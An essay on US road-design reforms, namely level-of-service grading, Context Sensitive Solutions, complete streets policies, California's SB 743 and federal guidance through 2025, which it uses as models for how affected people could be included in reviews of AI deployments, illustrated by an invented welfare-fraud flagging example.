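# Context Sensitive Solutions and complete streets as models for reviewing AI deployments

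## What do road design and the review of AI deployments have in common?

Context Sensitive Solutions (CSS) and complete streets are two approaches to road design that spread through US transport agencies from the late 1990s. Under CSS, the people a road affects and several professions besides engineering help set a project's purpose and shape its design from the start. A complete streets policy requires every street project to serve people walking, cycling, using transit and driving, whatever their age or ability, unless the agency approves an exception. Both were reactions against an older practice in which engineers designed roads mainly to move motor vehicles and judged designs by how well they did so.

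Organisations that use AI systems have a similar problem. They test a system against the goal they bought it for, often accuracy or lower costs, and the test can miss harm to people who had no part in choosing that goal. It is an open question whether the road reforms are a workable model for bringing those people into the review of AI. Research on roads and research on AI have developed largely separately, so inferring that residents could change an algorithm from proof that they changed a highway requires a separate argument.

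### Designing for the flow of vehicles

For decades US agencies left road design mostly to highway and traffic engineers, who chose routes, alignments and junctions on engineering grounds. The aim, according to a Federal Highway Administration fact sheet, *Context Sensitive Design / Context Sensitive Solutions (CSD/CSS)*, was the best service at the lowest construction cost. Federal funding reinforced this approach. From 1956 the federal government paid 90 per cent of interstate construction costs, and state engineers routed new freeways through old neighbourhoods and industrial districts to reach city centres. City planners had a more complex understanding of how freeways affect cities but had a subordinate role, according to an Access Magazine article condensing the 2013 book *Changing Lanes*. Agencies consulted architects only after the controversies of the 1960s began.

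Engineers also needed a way to tell good service from bad. The standard US reference for calculating how much traffic a road can carry is the *Highway Capacity Manual*, which first appeared in 1950. Its 1965 edition introduced the concept of level of service, according to the foreword of the Transportation Research Board's *Highway Capacity Manual* (2010). Level of service is a grade from A to F for how freely motor traffic flows. The underlying measure varies with the type of road: the National Academies' *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025) lists the density of vehicles for freeways and control delay for signalised junctions. Control delay is the average time each vehicle loses because of the signal. The manual's current thresholds, which Texas's transport department reprints in TxDOT's *Results and Measure of Effectiveness (MOEs)*, are these:

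| Grade | Average control delay at a signalised junction (seconds per vehicle) |
|---|---|
| A | 10 or less |
| B | over 10, up to 20 |
| C | over 20, up to 35 |
| D | over 35, up to 55 |
| E | over 55, up to 80 |
| F | over 80 |

A lane group that receives more traffic than it can carry gets an F whatever its delay. For a whole junction, delay alone decides.

These are today's numbers, which differ from those engineers used in the 1960s. An older method, which still appears in the City of Los Angeles' *Signalized Intersection Capacity Data*, graded junctions by "load factor", the share of green lights in the peak hour that traffic used fully. The 1994 manual used the time vehicles spent stopped and set the start of level of service F at 60 seconds, according to *LOS Designation in the Highway Capacity Manual (1994)*. Throughout these changes, engineers kept measuring the movement of vehicles.

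No law obliged cities to design for a good grade. Streetsblog USA's *LOS and Travel Projections* (2012) pointed out that the manual offers guidelines, and quoted the journalist Eric Jaffe's remark that the measure "hardened into convention". All 41 state-level transport departments that answered the National Academies survey still use level of service, and most departments aim for a D in urban areas and a C in rural ones. The grade can determine what gets built. In Illinois, the state may build an interchange at a junction if ordinary improvements would leave it at E or F in the design year.

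### A worked example

A junction where the main road is 44 feet wide and vehicles wait 60 seconds on average gets an E. Suppose the agency adds two 12-foot lanes and the average delay falls to 30 seconds, though the actual reduction would depend on traffic volumes and signal timing. The junction now gets a C, one grade better than the usual urban target, so the project has succeeded by the agency's own measure.

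A person crossing the main road on foot now has 68 feet to cover. California's signal manual, Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), recommends a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second as the normal basis for timing a crossing. At that speed:

- before the widening, 44 ÷ 3.5 = about 12.6 seconds in the road;
- after it, 68 ÷ 3.5 = about 19.4 seconds.

Pedestrians spend 55 per cent longer in front of the traffic, and the increase in seconds is largest for the slowest walkers. Where older or disabled people routinely cross, Caltrans advises engineers to consider a walking speed of 2.8 feet per second. At that speed, the crossing time rises from 15.7 seconds to 24.3.

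The grade reflects only the time drivers save. Pedestrians' crossing time affects it only because the signal has to hold the main road at red until they are across, and a longer red delays vehicles more. *Level of Service for Bicycles and Pedestrians*, from the local advocacy group Our Streets Minneapolis, gives a real example. At Hiawatha Avenue and East 28th Street, someone on foot or on a bicycle might wait two minutes or more for a walk signal, with no effect on the junction's grade. If drivers on Hiawatha had to wait that long, the grade would be much worse.

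The profession did respond to this. The 2010 manual was the first to account for the effects of cars on cyclists and pedestrians, and it gave engineers a way to assess a street from each traveller's point of view. But more than a decade after its publication, many agencies had not adopted this better measure. In the National Academies survey, 14 of 40 departments reported having no method for assessing pedestrian service at signalised junctions. When asked why they did not use the manual's grades, mostly those for people outside cars, twelve departments said that such analysis was unnecessary or not their job, and seven said that the method was too complex, was inaccurate or did not reflect what users perceive.

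### What the grade left out

Delays at crossings are minor compared with the other harms of wide, fast roads. These roads cut people off from places they used to reach on foot, which planners call severance, yet conventional analysis counted a wider road as an improvement. Severance also harms transit, since most transit trips include a walk, as Planetizen's *Multi-Modal Level-Of-Service Goes Mainstream* observes. The transportation planner Gary Toth complained in PlannersWeb (2010) that engineers typically calculated the level-of-service grade for the peak hour, using traffic projections about 20 years ahead. As a result, he argued, they built roads that were too big for most of the day and became speedways outside the peak.

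Displacing people or running through poor neighbourhoods and parks did not lower a road's grade. AARP, the US organisation for older people, cites federal estimates that interstate construction displaced more than 475,000 households and over a million people. According to *Busting the Trust*, a Federal Highway Administration history (Weingroff, 2013), agencies often routed urban interstates through the poorest neighbourhoods, many of them Black, and sometimes through parks to spare homes and businesses.

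Residents forced the matter in what historians call the freeway revolts. People in dozens of cities held rallies, disrupted council meetings and in some cases chained themselves to trees. Boston's revolt did the most to change an official's mind. Francis Sargent, a former public works commissioner who had backed the state's road programme, became governor of Massachusetts in 1969 and within days met a crowd protesting against two planned expressways. A year later he said on television that he and his colleagues had been wrong to think highways were the only answer. He ordered a study of whether to build the roads at all, as well as where and how, and in 1972 he dropped the planned routes. That choice put hundreds of millions of federal dollars at risk. Weingroff explains that until 1973, Congress did not let states give up an urban interstate and spend an equivalent sum on transit.

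New laws gave objectors grounds to sue. One 1966 act protected public parks, another covered historic places, and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to consider a project's environmental effects before going ahead. Agencies describe those effects in an environmental impact statement, but the act does not require them to choose the least harmful design. Opponents still used these laws to block projects or get them changed.

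The Century Freeway in Los Angeles shows how this worked and how much it could delay a road. The state expected the freeway to displace about 21,000 people. In February 1972, a month before construction was due to start, four couples living on the route sued, joined by civil rights and environmental organisations. In July, a federal judge halted the work and required an impact statement, further hearings on noise and air pollution, and studies of whether displaced residents could find other housing. By then the state had taken about 11,000 homes and apartments. Work stopped for nine years. The freeway opened in 1993 with heavy landscaping, carpool lanes and housing for displaced residents, and a light rail line followed. Access Magazine reports that the project took more than 30 years from inception to completion, nearly three times as long as normal.

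In Syracuse, New York, every mayor and most planners and large employers supported two interstates that divided the city centre and dispersed Italian-American, Jewish and African-American neighbourhoods. In Memphis, opponents won a Supreme Court case that kept an interstate out of Overton Park, which lies in an affluent and mostly white district. A few cities don't establish a pattern, but they give reason to doubt that the loudest objections came from the places with the most to lose.

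Designers use Context Sensitive Solutions (CSS) to try to hear objections before anyone sues. The federal fact sheet defines it as a process in which designers first ask why a project is needed, then give safety, mobility and community values equal attention, with citizens as members of the design team. A complete streets policy requires designers to provide for every kind of traveller by default, and the agency must justify leaving anyone out.

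### The same gap in AI

An AI deployment is the use of an AI system in a particular setting, as distinct from building the underlying model. If a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes and a welfare office uses the same model to sort claims, those are two deployments, and each could hurt different people. Affected people include anyone the system acts on or its errors reach, whether or not they use it. In the welfare office, the caseworker uses the system, while the claimant may never learn that it exists.

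A deployment review is any process that examines an AI deployment for harm, before or during use, and can lead to the deployment being changed, delayed or stopped. Such a review can use an impact assessment, which is a written forecast of the system's effects on people, made by or for the organisation that deploys it. The closest equivalent in road building is the environmental impact statement.

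An invented example shows the parallel with road design. Suppose the welfare office handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and installs a system to flag suspicious ones. The system flags 1,600 of the fraudulent claims, but also 3 per cent of the 98,000 honest ones, or 2,940 claims. Since it sorts 96,660 claims correctly, the office can report 96.7 per cent accuracy and a saving in staff time. But nearly two in three of the 4,540 claimants flagged are honest. The accuracy score counts each of them the same as one missed fraud, even though 2,940 households will go without money they are owed if the office suspends payments while it investigates.

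A careful tester would report wrongly flagged claims separately, much as a careful engineer can now assess a junction for pedestrians. That helps, but error counts miss some harm. Test data don't show who has stopped claiming for fear of an accusation, just as a count of delayed vehicles doesn't show who has given up on crossing the road on foot, so someone would have to ask these people directly.

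The comparison has limits. Road agencies all used the same grade, so reformers had a single measure to challenge, whereas organisations that deploy AI choose their own tests and can change them from one purchase to the next. People affected by a road can also find each other because they live along it, which may be harder for people affected by an AI deployment.

### Noticed, recorded, acted on

A review catches a harm when someone notices it, it is recorded, and the deployment changes as a result. Any of these can fail to happen even if the other two do. The person waiting two minutes at Hiawatha Avenue notices the problem, but the grade that engineers consult doesn't account for it. An environmental impact statement can record the loss of a neighbourhood in great detail, and the agency may still build the road. On the Century Freeway all three eventually happened, but too late for the households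 that had already gone.

The evidence for each is different. Researchers can study noticing fairly directly by describing a system to people and asking what could go wrong, but the answers do not show whether any organisation would have written the worry down. Researchers can inspect records only where organisations publish them. Action is the hardest to attribute to the public, because an organisation may drop a system over its cost, a lawsuit or bad press and credit the public afterwards. Even in Boston, where Sargent listened to the protesters and later stopped the roads, a long technical review came in between, so the order of events alone does not show how much the protesters influenced his decision.

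## How do Context Sensitive Solutions and complete streets change a road project?

Context Sensitive Solutions relies on participation, which has to begin before anyone draws a route, while a complete streets policy sets a rule that applies no matter who attends the meetings. California took a different approach in 2013, when it passed a law to change how planners measure a project's effect on traffic.

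### What the CSS principles ask for

The principles go back to *Thinking Beyond the Pavement*, an invitation-only workshop that Maryland's highway agency held in May 1998 with the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) and AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. Participants listed the qualities of a good project and the characteristics of a good process. Both lists appear in *A Guide to Best Practices for Achieving Context Sensitive Solutions* (2002) from NCHRP, the research programme that state highway departments sponsor.

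The seven qualities describe a road that meets a purpose on which a full range of stakeholders has agreed, is safe for its users and the community, and is in harmony with its surroundings. It should also exceed the expectations of designers and stakeholders, use everyone's time and money efficiently, cause little disruption during construction and add lasting value. The eight process characteristics are more practical. The agency should:

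- communicate openly with all stakeholders, early and continuously;
- tailor the process to the circumstances and examine several alternatives;
- set up a team of several disciplines early, and include the public;
- understand the landscape, the community and its valued resources before starting engineering design;
- agree the project's purpose and scope with stakeholders before going further;
- fit public involvement to the project, and include informal meetings;
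- use a full range of tools, such as visualisations, to explain the alternatives;
- secure the commitment of senior officials and local leaders.

Some of this is hard to check, such as whether a road "achieves a level of excellence in people's minds". The National Academies' *Quantifying the Benefits of Context Sensitive Solutions* (2009) made the ideas easier to test by setting out 15 principles, each with criteria for applying it. Nine concern how the agency works. The other six concern the result, which should be safe, suit its physical and social setting, respond to community concerns, look good, make effective use of the agency's resources and have lasting value.

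### The steps of a CSS project

An agency starts by forming a team suited to the project. Highway engineers develop the design criteria and look after safety and traffic flow. Environmental managers assess the effects of each alternative and propose ways to reduce the damage. According to NCHRP, public involvement specialists work out who should take part and turn their comments into information that technical staff can use. Under the 2009 criteria, the agency should identify the team starting at scoping, when it decides what the project will cover. It should give every member's input "due consideration", which is weaker than a vote.

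The team then identifies the people outside it who have a stake in the project. The National Academies list resource agencies, elected officials, neighbourhood organisations, businesses and interest groups as stakeholders, and have a separate principle for the wider public, meaning everyone with an interest in the project or affected by it. The team has to do more to reach these people than hold the public hearings the law requires. FHWA's *Public Involvement Techniques for Transportation Decision-Making* advises that a core group of participants should reflect the range of affected interests, and that agencies sometimes need to pay participants' expenses or train them in planning methods and terms.

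Participants' influence on a project varies a good deal. NCHRP's *Going the Distance Together* (2010) distinguishes four levels: informing people, consulting them, sharing some decisions with them, and collaborating with them over the whole life of the project. An agency that only sends out newsletters involves the public at the lowest level.

The next step is the purpose and need statement, which describes the problem the project is meant to solve. Under the 2009 criteria, the team writes it early, bases it on consensus with stakeholders and the public, and uses it to set the measures everyone will use to judge the designs. Outsiders probably have the most to gain at this step. If the statement describes the problem as too little room for traffic, a wider road is the obvious answer and residents can argue only about its details. If the problem is that children can't safely reach a school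 across the road, a new crossing or a lower speed may solve it without widening the road.

Designers then develop alternatives, each as fully as the stage of the project allows. The criteria require the agency to offer not building as a "genuine alternative". Including it only as a baseline does not meet this requirement, because nobody could choose it. The criteria for comparing alternatives should also be objective. On one state project that FHWA describes, committees agreed on 26 criteria, each with performance measures, and used software to rank the designs against them. The committees treated decisions as "frozen" once made, so that nobody could keep reopening them, and members who disagreed wrote a minority report. *Going the Distance Together* instead recommends that the group look for the unmet need behind an objection and revise the agreement to meet it.

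Stakeholders' wishes often conflict with standard dimensions, which designers usually take from AASHTO's design manual, the Green Book. The manual gives designers more freedom than many of them use. For example, they can choose a lower design speed or a narrower shoulder if the setting justifies it. When they go below the recommended values, they usually have to explain why in writing, partly to protect the agency if someone crashes and sues.

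Besides these exceptions, the agency should record the purpose and need statement, the full range of alternatives, safety concerns and how it dealt with them, and the reasons for each design choice. It should also list every commitment it makes to the public, confirm before the project ends that it has kept them all, and maintain them for as long as the road is in service. A later version of the principles, set out by Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT), encourages stakeholders to monitor the process with the agency. Without these steps, a concern that a resident raises at a meeting may never get into the file, or may be recorded but forgotten when a contractor starts work.

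### Paris Pike

Paris Pike runs for about 13 miles past horse farms between Lexington and Paris, Kentucky. The National Academies use it as a case study and credit it with meeting 10 of the 15 principles. The main decisions came before the 1998 workshop, so its designers worked out the method during the project.

In 1966 Kentucky's transport department began studying how to make the Paris to Lexington road safer. The road had two narrow lanes and no paved shoulders, and small hills hid turning cars and slow farm machinery from the drivers behind. *The Paris to Lexington Road Reconstruction Project* (Werkmeister and Hancher, 2001), an evaluation for the department, reports that crashes were about as frequent as on other rural two-lane roads, but the fatality rate was more than twice as high.

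According to FHWA's *Preserving a Sense of Place* (2003), the department had a plan by 1973 for a four-lane divided highway with a uniform 40-foot median. FHWA approved the environmental impact statement in June 1973. The department did not hold a public hearing until August 1975, when residents could only react to a finished proposal.

Citizens, farmers and landowners objected that the highway would destroy mature trees, horse farm frontages and historic stone walls, according to Kentucky Living's *Tomorrow's Road*. Landowners and a local conservation group, the Land and Nature Trust of the Bluegrass, sued the state and won an injunction. Accounts of the case give different dates, but FHWA puts the injunction in 1979, which fits Werkmeister and Hancher's remark that it was 14 years old when the court lifted it in September 1993. The department cancelled the project in 1980.

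In practice, the area therefore had a no-build alternative for several years, and people kept dying on the road. After a series of fatal crashes in the mid-1980s, the department tried again, but this time it talked to people first. In 1986 it met with property owners, the land trust, local planners and a group called Citizens for Four-Laning Paris Pike. It studied alternative corridors and spent a year sharing its findings. Staff also took landowners on "hayride tours" of the proposed corridor. *Documentation of Context-Sensitive Design Case Studies* (Pigman, Hartman and colleagues, 2002) lists these tours among the events that won the public over.

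In 1991 the parties reached a memorandum of agreement that allowed four lanes in return for protecting the landscape. In 1993 they added design specifications, including grass shoulders, preserved rock walls and farm entrances, and guardrails that would blend into the surroundings. FHWA's *Paris Pike* reports that groups once opposed to the road endorsed the final version.

An advisory task force of 11 people then oversaw the work. State and federal highway officials co-chaired it, and the other members included the state's historic preservation officer, local government representatives, two conservation groups, a landscape architect, a civil engineer and one citizen representative. Although it was called advisory, the task force was responsible for project decisions, so the department's staff had to persuade its members.

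The official purpose and need statement, which Pigman and colleagues reproduce, hardly reflects any of this. It lists the road's importance to the regional network, its lack of capacity for existing and future traffic, its inadequate geometry and its safety problems. Apart from a vague reference to "social demands", it covers only conventional engineering concerns. The objectors' priorities became binding through the memorandum of agreement, which the state signed while a court was still blocking construction. Paris Pike is therefore good evidence that residents can reshape a road when they have legal leverage, but weaker evidence of what they can achieve when they are only invited to take part.

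The new design differed visibly from the 1973 plan. The designers laid out the northbound and southbound lanes separately, with a median of varying width that spared the healthiest trees. The road curves around hills that a conventional design would have cut through, which also saved on earthworks. Crews built or rebuilt more than three miles of dry-stone wall after a master mason from Scotland trained local workers. They stripped and stored the topsoil that the horse farms depend on, then put it back at its original depth. For safety, engineers eliminated left turns into private drives, made room for horse trailers to turn around and lowered speeds to 45 mph near the towns, according to FHWA's *Community Engagement Through Context Sensitive Solutions*.

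These commitments remained in place during construction. The department accepted bids only from contractors that had passed a special assessment, and the project's partners met every two weeks. The department had also asked the contractors to comment on the plans, but rejected most of their suggestions because they conflicted with the design restrictions. Workers finished the road in 2003. A commission set up by the two local governments still reviews development within 1,000 feet of either side of the road. *Paris Pike Corridor Commission keeps tabs on development proposals* (Johnson, 2023) reports that it was active in 2023.

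Werkmeister and Hancher found that two segments of Paris Pike cost $4.56 million a mile in 2001 prices, compared with $2.51 million for six similar Kentucky projects. Design fees were an estimated three to four times the normal level. But changes to contracts after work had begun added only 2 per cent to the price, compared with 5.4 per cent on the other six projects. Much of the extra money went on what people had asked for, such as walls and careful handling of soil and trees, so the figures don't show what the consultation cost. Werkmeister and Hancher still concluded that agencies should keep such a costly process for "very special projects", whereas, according to NCHRP's 2002 guide, CSS applies almost everywhere.

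### Who was missing from Paris Pike

The property owners who stopped the first design had more influence than most people whom highways displace. Werkmeister and Hancher call them "extremely influential" and their protest "well-connected". Even so, not all of them felt that the process had worked for them. In a survey with 54 respondents, 84.5 per cent of those who answered said the project organisation represented all interested parties, but only 61.2 per cent said it represented their own interests. Just over half expected fair compensation for their losses.

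CSS can also serve communities with less political influence. Kentucky later used a similar approach when it planned to extend another Lexington road, Newtown Pike, through Davis Bottom, a historically low-income neighbourhood. FHWA reports that an independent advisory committee helped planners gather local knowledge, and that the project provided affordable replacement housing and dealt with old contamination. Because these residents had less power to demand a say, the agency had to make a deliberate effort to include them.

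Cyclists and pedestrians fared worse on Paris Pike, which FHWA acknowledges does not provide for them. FHWA says local bicycle associations never asked for this because the old road had a reputation for being unsafe to walk or cycle on. The danger kept people from using the road, so nobody spoke for them when the state rebuilt it. FHWA advises future project teams to contact community organisations earlier. This would help only if the agency thinks of the right organisations and they have the time to take part.

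### Complete streets: a rule about whom the design must serve

LaPlante and McCann's *Complete Streets* (2008) describes Context Sensitive Solutions (CSS) as a process for fitting a project to its location, and complete streets as a change to an agency's everyday practice. Under a complete streets policy, planners consider every way of travelling at every stage of almost every project, whether they are widening a major road or repairing a traffic signal. Because this is routine, it should not need extra time or money. LaPlante, a traffic engineer, and McCann, the coordinator of the coalition that promotes complete streets policies, regard the two approaches as complementary.

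Cities and states have adopted the rule in different legal forms. Salt Lake City used an executive order, Seattle an ordinance and Charlotte a set of design guidelines, while Illinois passed a state law. The coalition's advice on what a policy should contain has changed over the years, but its main parts have been fairly stable:

- a list of the people whom streets must serve, by means of travel and by age and ability;
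- a statement that the rule covers all projects and phases, including maintenance;
- a short list of exceptions, with a named person or body to approve them;
- design guidance that engineers must use;
- performance measures and a plan for putting the policy into effect.

Under a complete streets policy, the layout depends on the road. A busy city street might need bus stops, cycle lanes and wide pavements, whereas a paved shoulder may be enough on a rural road with few walkers. LaPlante and McCann recommend that agencies adopting the policy revise their procedures, rewrite their design manuals, retrain staff and collect new data on how well streets serve each group of users. Massachusetts, for example, produced a manual that covers every kind of traveller in every chapter, rather than giving walking, cycling and transit separate chapters.

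The exceptions procedure gives the rule its force. The coalition accepts a few main grounds for leaving a group out: the law bans that group from the road, as it bans pedestrians from most motorways; the cost would be excessively disproportionate to the need or likely use; or the agency has documented that there is no need now and will be none in future. A planner who wants an exception has to state the ground and supply evidence, and a senior official or committee decides. The coalition's more recent guidance also asks for public notice before approval. Under CSS, a cyclist has to come to a meeting and ask for a safe place to ride, whereas a complete streets policy requires the agency to explain in writing why it isn't providing one, even if no cyclist has contacted it.

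Such a rule would have complicated the agreement on Paris Pike. The participants chose grass shoulders because they looked right and kept the paved surface narrow, but LaPlante and McCann suggest paved shoulders for rural roads. Under the rule, the state would have had to pave the shoulder, build a separate path or defend an exception. Nobody can say which it would have chosen, but it would at least have had to consider people who weren't on the task force.

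The rule also has weaknesses. Words such as "disproportionate" leave room for judgement, and the official who approves an exception often works for the agency that wants it. If people avoid a road because it is dangerous, low use is poor evidence of low need. A complete streets policy also protects people only as members of the groups it lists, such as pedestrians and wheelchair users, and not as tenants whose homes are in the road's path. Residents of Davis Bottom needed replacement housing, which a rule about pavements and cycle lanes would not have provided.

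An agency can also comply and still serve pedestrians badly. If it widens the junction from 44 feet to 68 feet, engineers might add a refuge in the middle so that people cross about 34 feet at a time, which takes just under 10 seconds at 3.5 feet per second. This is safer than crossing all 68 feet at once, but the whole trip could take longer if pedestrians have to wait for a second signal at the refuge. The delay may go unnoticed if the agency doesn't measure pedestrians' travel time. LaPlante and McCann calculate that a 1,200-foot detour to reach a crossing takes a pedestrian five minutes. A driver at 30 mph covers two and a half miles in that time, and few agencies would impose a detour that long on motorists without accounting for the delay.

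### SB 743: changing the measure

The California Environmental Quality Act requires public agencies to assess a project's significant effects on the environment before approving it. For decades, planners treated traffic delay as one of those effects and generally assessed it by level of service. Senate Bill 743, which became law in 2013, required the state to find another measure. The state chose vehicle miles travelled, the total distance that people drive because of a project, and the change took effect statewide in July 2020.

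In an invented example, a developer proposes 300 flats beside a railway station, near a junction where vehicles wait 54 seconds on average. The new residents' cars raise the delay to 57 seconds, which lowers the junction's level-of-service grade from D to E. Another developer proposes 300 houses on the edge of the region. They also add three seconds to the delay at the nearest junction, but it rises from 15 seconds to 18 and the grade stays at B. By this measure, the flats cause the problem, and their developer may have to pay for a wider road.

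Now suppose that the region's residents drive 20 miles a day on average, and that people in the flats would drive 12 and those in the houses 30. State guidance suggests that residents of new homes should drive at least 15 per cent less than the existing average, which here means 17 miles or less, so the flats pass but the houses don't. The projects are the same and nobody new has joined the review, but the planners now find harm in a different place. A finding of significant harm doesn't automatically stop a project. The agency must require feasible ways to reduce the harm, and it can still approve the project if it explains in writing why the benefits outweigh the remaining harm.

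A wider road can attract additional driving, which planners call induced travel, and those extra miles now count against a project judged by vehicle miles travelled. The state rules let agencies choose their own measure for projects that add road capacity, and Caltrans, California's transport department, chose vehicle miles travelled for state highways. Cities may still use level of service outside environmental review, for example in their general plans.

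The new measure also omits some effects. In the junction example, the driver's saving of 30 seconds no longer counts as an environmental benefit, and any induced traffic counts against the project. But neither the old measure nor the new one counts the pedestrian's extra seven seconds in the road. The legislature wanted to cut greenhouse gas emissions and encourage building near transit, and the new measure suits those aims. Anyone who wants to know whether an older person can get across the road has to measure that separately.

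### Three ways to change a decision

Reformers can therefore change who takes part, whom the design must serve, or what the agency measures. They can make any of these changes without the others, and each leaves different people unprotected.

| What changes | Road example | Who or what it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | CSS: a task force with power over the design of Paris Pike | People who don't attend and whom nobody represents |
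| Whom the design must serve | Complete streets: every kind of traveller, unless an official approves an exception | People and harms outside the policy's list |
| What the agency measures | SB 743: distance driven in place of delay | Any harm that the new measure doesn't count |

These changes can also support one another. Participants in a CSS project can help set the measures in the purpose and need statement, and a complete streets policy can require an agency to count pedestrians' delays. The road cases don't prove that the same changes would work for AI, but the distinction between them applies there too. In the welfare office example, claimants could join the panel that decides whether to use the system. The office could have to show that the system works for people with irregular incomes, even if none of them is on the panel. Or it could judge the system by how many honest households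 have their payments suspended rather than by overall accuracy.

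## How did the approach enter US federal guidance, and has it lasted?

FHWA distributes tens of billions of dollars a year to the states, which decide how to spend them. Congress and FHWA can require the agencies that design roads to take an approach, permit them to take it, or advise them to. For most of the past 30 years, federal support for CSS and complete streets consisted of permission and advice, neither of which is binding. Since February 2025, the Trump administration has withdrawn much of the advice and cancelled some of the grants.

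### Permission and advice, 1995 to 2005

Congress took an early step towards this approach in the National Highway System Designation Act of 1995. The system, then about 161,000 miles long, is a network of nationally important roads that includes the interstates. FHWA's *Draft Section by Section Analysis* of the act explains that designs for these roads must take into account planned traffic, safety, durability and economy of maintenance. Designs "may" also take into account the surroundings, the effects on communities and the environment, and access for other modes of transport, but the act did not require engineers to consider these factors.

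The new permission did not cover interstates, which had provoked many of the freeway revolts. But a separate clause let the transportation secretary approve any project on the network that preserved environmental, scenic or historic values, if it was also safe and served its traffic.

In 1997 FHWA published *Flexibility in Highway Design*, a guide it developed with AASHTO and with cycling, preservation and scenery groups. *A Message from the Administrator*, FHWA's opening letter, states that the guide "does not attempt to create new standards". The guide was meant to show designers how much freedom they already had, and to get them to consider community concerns before major decisions limited their options. The CSS principles produced at a 1998 workshop had no legal force either. FHWA first formally endorsed the approach in writing in January 2002, when its administrator, Mary Peters, sent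 a memo asking field managers to introduce it where it was missing and sustain it where it existed.

FHWA then set 30 September 2007 as the deadline for all 50 states to use CSS on their projects "and/or" integrated approaches to planning and environmental review. Because of the "or", a state could meet the target without using CSS. In January 2006, the agency was still only "encouraging" states to adopt CSS.

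The 2005 transport act put the principles into statute. Title 23 of the U.S. Code lets the secretary write criteria for applying the community and environmental factors from 1995, and requires the secretary to consider a list of publications when doing so. The 2005 act put the 1997 guide and the workshop's qualities and characteristics on that list. The duty falls on the secretary, not the states, and applies only if the secretary decides to write criteria. *Making Mobility Improvements a Community Asset* (Bochner, Storey and Lehnert, 2010), a Texas Transportation Institute report, described CSS as federal policy but found no federal requirement to use it.

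### Uptake in the states

In 2006 an FHWA team leader declared in the agency's magazine, Public Roads, that CSS was "here to stay". But Bochner and colleagues report that, in an audit of the states a year later, only nine states and the District of Columbia had integrated CSS into their ongoing work. Fifteen states had yet to make a real start, and the other 26 were somewhere in between.

AASHTO's *Above and Beyond* credits 41 states with "significant progress". That is hard to reconcile with the audit, which implies that at most 35 states had properly begun. The audit is probably the better guide to everyday practice, because AASHTO was describing its own members and "progress" is a looser test than integration.

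A majority of states had a statement that designers should or may use CSS, according to Bochner and colleagues, but most did not use it widely. Massachusetts, Kentucky, Maryland, Pennsylvania and Minnesota had CSS in their policies or manuals in some form. Texas's manuals also referred to CSS documents, yet the audit placed the state among the 15 that had not really started.

Bochner and colleagues helped run workshops in Texas between 2006 and 2009 and heard why agencies were reluctant to use CSS. Some feared that it would add cost and time or weaken their control over decisions. Others saw it as one more federal "unfunded mandate", although it was not a mandate. Staff seldom used it unless their directors told them to. The researchers, who favoured CSS and were training people to use it, concluded that the fastest way to spread it would be to require it on every project that uses federal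 funds. Congress did not require it. In 2016, nine years after the deadline for all 50 states, FHWA began a new round of CSS technical assistance for six states.

### A duty to consider, and fewer fixed rules

Congress strengthened the 1995 law in the FAST Act of 2015, replacing "may take into account" with "shall consider". Everett (2016), in *Design Standards and Section 1404 of the FAST Act*, told FHWA's field offices that the community and environmental factors had been optional and that designs must now consider them all. Smart Growth America, home of the National Complete Streets Coalition, highlighted the requirement to consider access for every mode of transport.

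The duty applies to new roads, reconstruction and most resurfacing on the National Highway System, but still not to interstates. After considering the harm to a neighbourhood, an agency can build the road anyway, as it can after an environmental impact statement. The law requires designers to consider effects on the community but not to ask the community about them. Environmental law separately requires agencies to involve the public, but the fuller participation that CSS calls for appears in this part of the statute only in the secretary's list of publications.

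FHWA also removed rules that had hindered such designs. In 1985 it had given priority to 13 design criteria because of their perceived effect on safety and traffic operations. An agency that wanted to depart from one, for example by building narrower lanes, had to apply for an exemption. In May 2016 FHWA cut the list to ten criteria for freeways and other roads with a design speed of 50 mph or more, and to two for slower roads.

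The rules had affected many ordinary city streets in the national network. New Haven, Connecticut, needed more than half a dozen exemptions to replace part of a sunken highway with a boulevard, according to Streetsblog USA's *It Just Got Easier for Cities to Design Walkable, Bikeable Streets*. Ian Lockwood, a former city transport director, recalled engineers dismissing residents' requests with the excuse that FHWA would not allow them. FHWA had found little evidence that the discarded rules improved safety, and it counted only seven opponents of the change among 2,327 public comments. The change removed one reason for refusing a crossing or a cycle lane, though it did not require anyone to build one.

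### The 2021 infrastructure act and the memos that followed

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 contains the most direct federal support for complete streets. Section 11206 requires states and metropolitan planning organisations to spend at least 2.5 per cent of certain federal planning funds on work such as adopting complete streets standards. This requirement covers planning budgets, not the design of any particular street. Under the act, signs, signals and road markings must now promote the "safety, inclusion, and mobility of all users" to receive federal agreement. The act also lets cities choose which federally recognised design guide to use on their own roads outside the National Highway System, even if the state uses a different one.

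The act also created Safe Streets and Roads for All, a grant programme that pays communities directly rather than through state transport departments. When choosing projects, the secretary must consider how much each is likely to reduce deaths and serious injuries among road users, including pedestrians and cyclists.

The House version of the bill would have restricted federal money for new highway capacity until states showed progress on repairs, but the Senate rewrote the highway section and dropped the restriction. In December 2021 FHWA's acting head, Stephanie Pollack, issued a memo telling staff to encourage states to put repairs first and to consider equity, transit, and the safety of cyclists and pedestrians. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Revised Guidance and Retracted Documents*, Republicans complained that the memo borrowed language from the failed House bill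 and prepared to force a vote against it. In February 2023 Pollack's successor replaced it with a shorter memo confirming that states could spend the money as they saw fit.

By then FHWA staff had copied the priorities into the guidance for individual funding programmes, where they lasted longer than the memo. The guidance encouraged but did not require crosswalks, bicycle lanes and bus stops in a section on complete streets, and public consultation in a section on equity.

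### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the new administration deleted FHWA's complete streets website. *‘Complete Streets’ Webpage Deleted in Federal Purge* (Litman, 2025) relays Streetsblog writer Kea Wilson's description of the site as a collection of largely publicly funded research that communities used to persuade sceptics. Safety advocates rushed to save copies.

On 10 March the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, rescinded the memos of 2021 and 2023. His department argued in *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Rescinds Memos Issued By Biden Administration* (2025) that the memos had no basis in statute, displaced powers that the law gives to states and added costly burdens. The complaint about states' powers is weak against the 2023 memo, which expressly left spending decisions to the states. It is stronger against the 2021 memo, because Pollack was promoting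 priorities that Congress had just declined to write into law, though she too could only encourage states to follow them.

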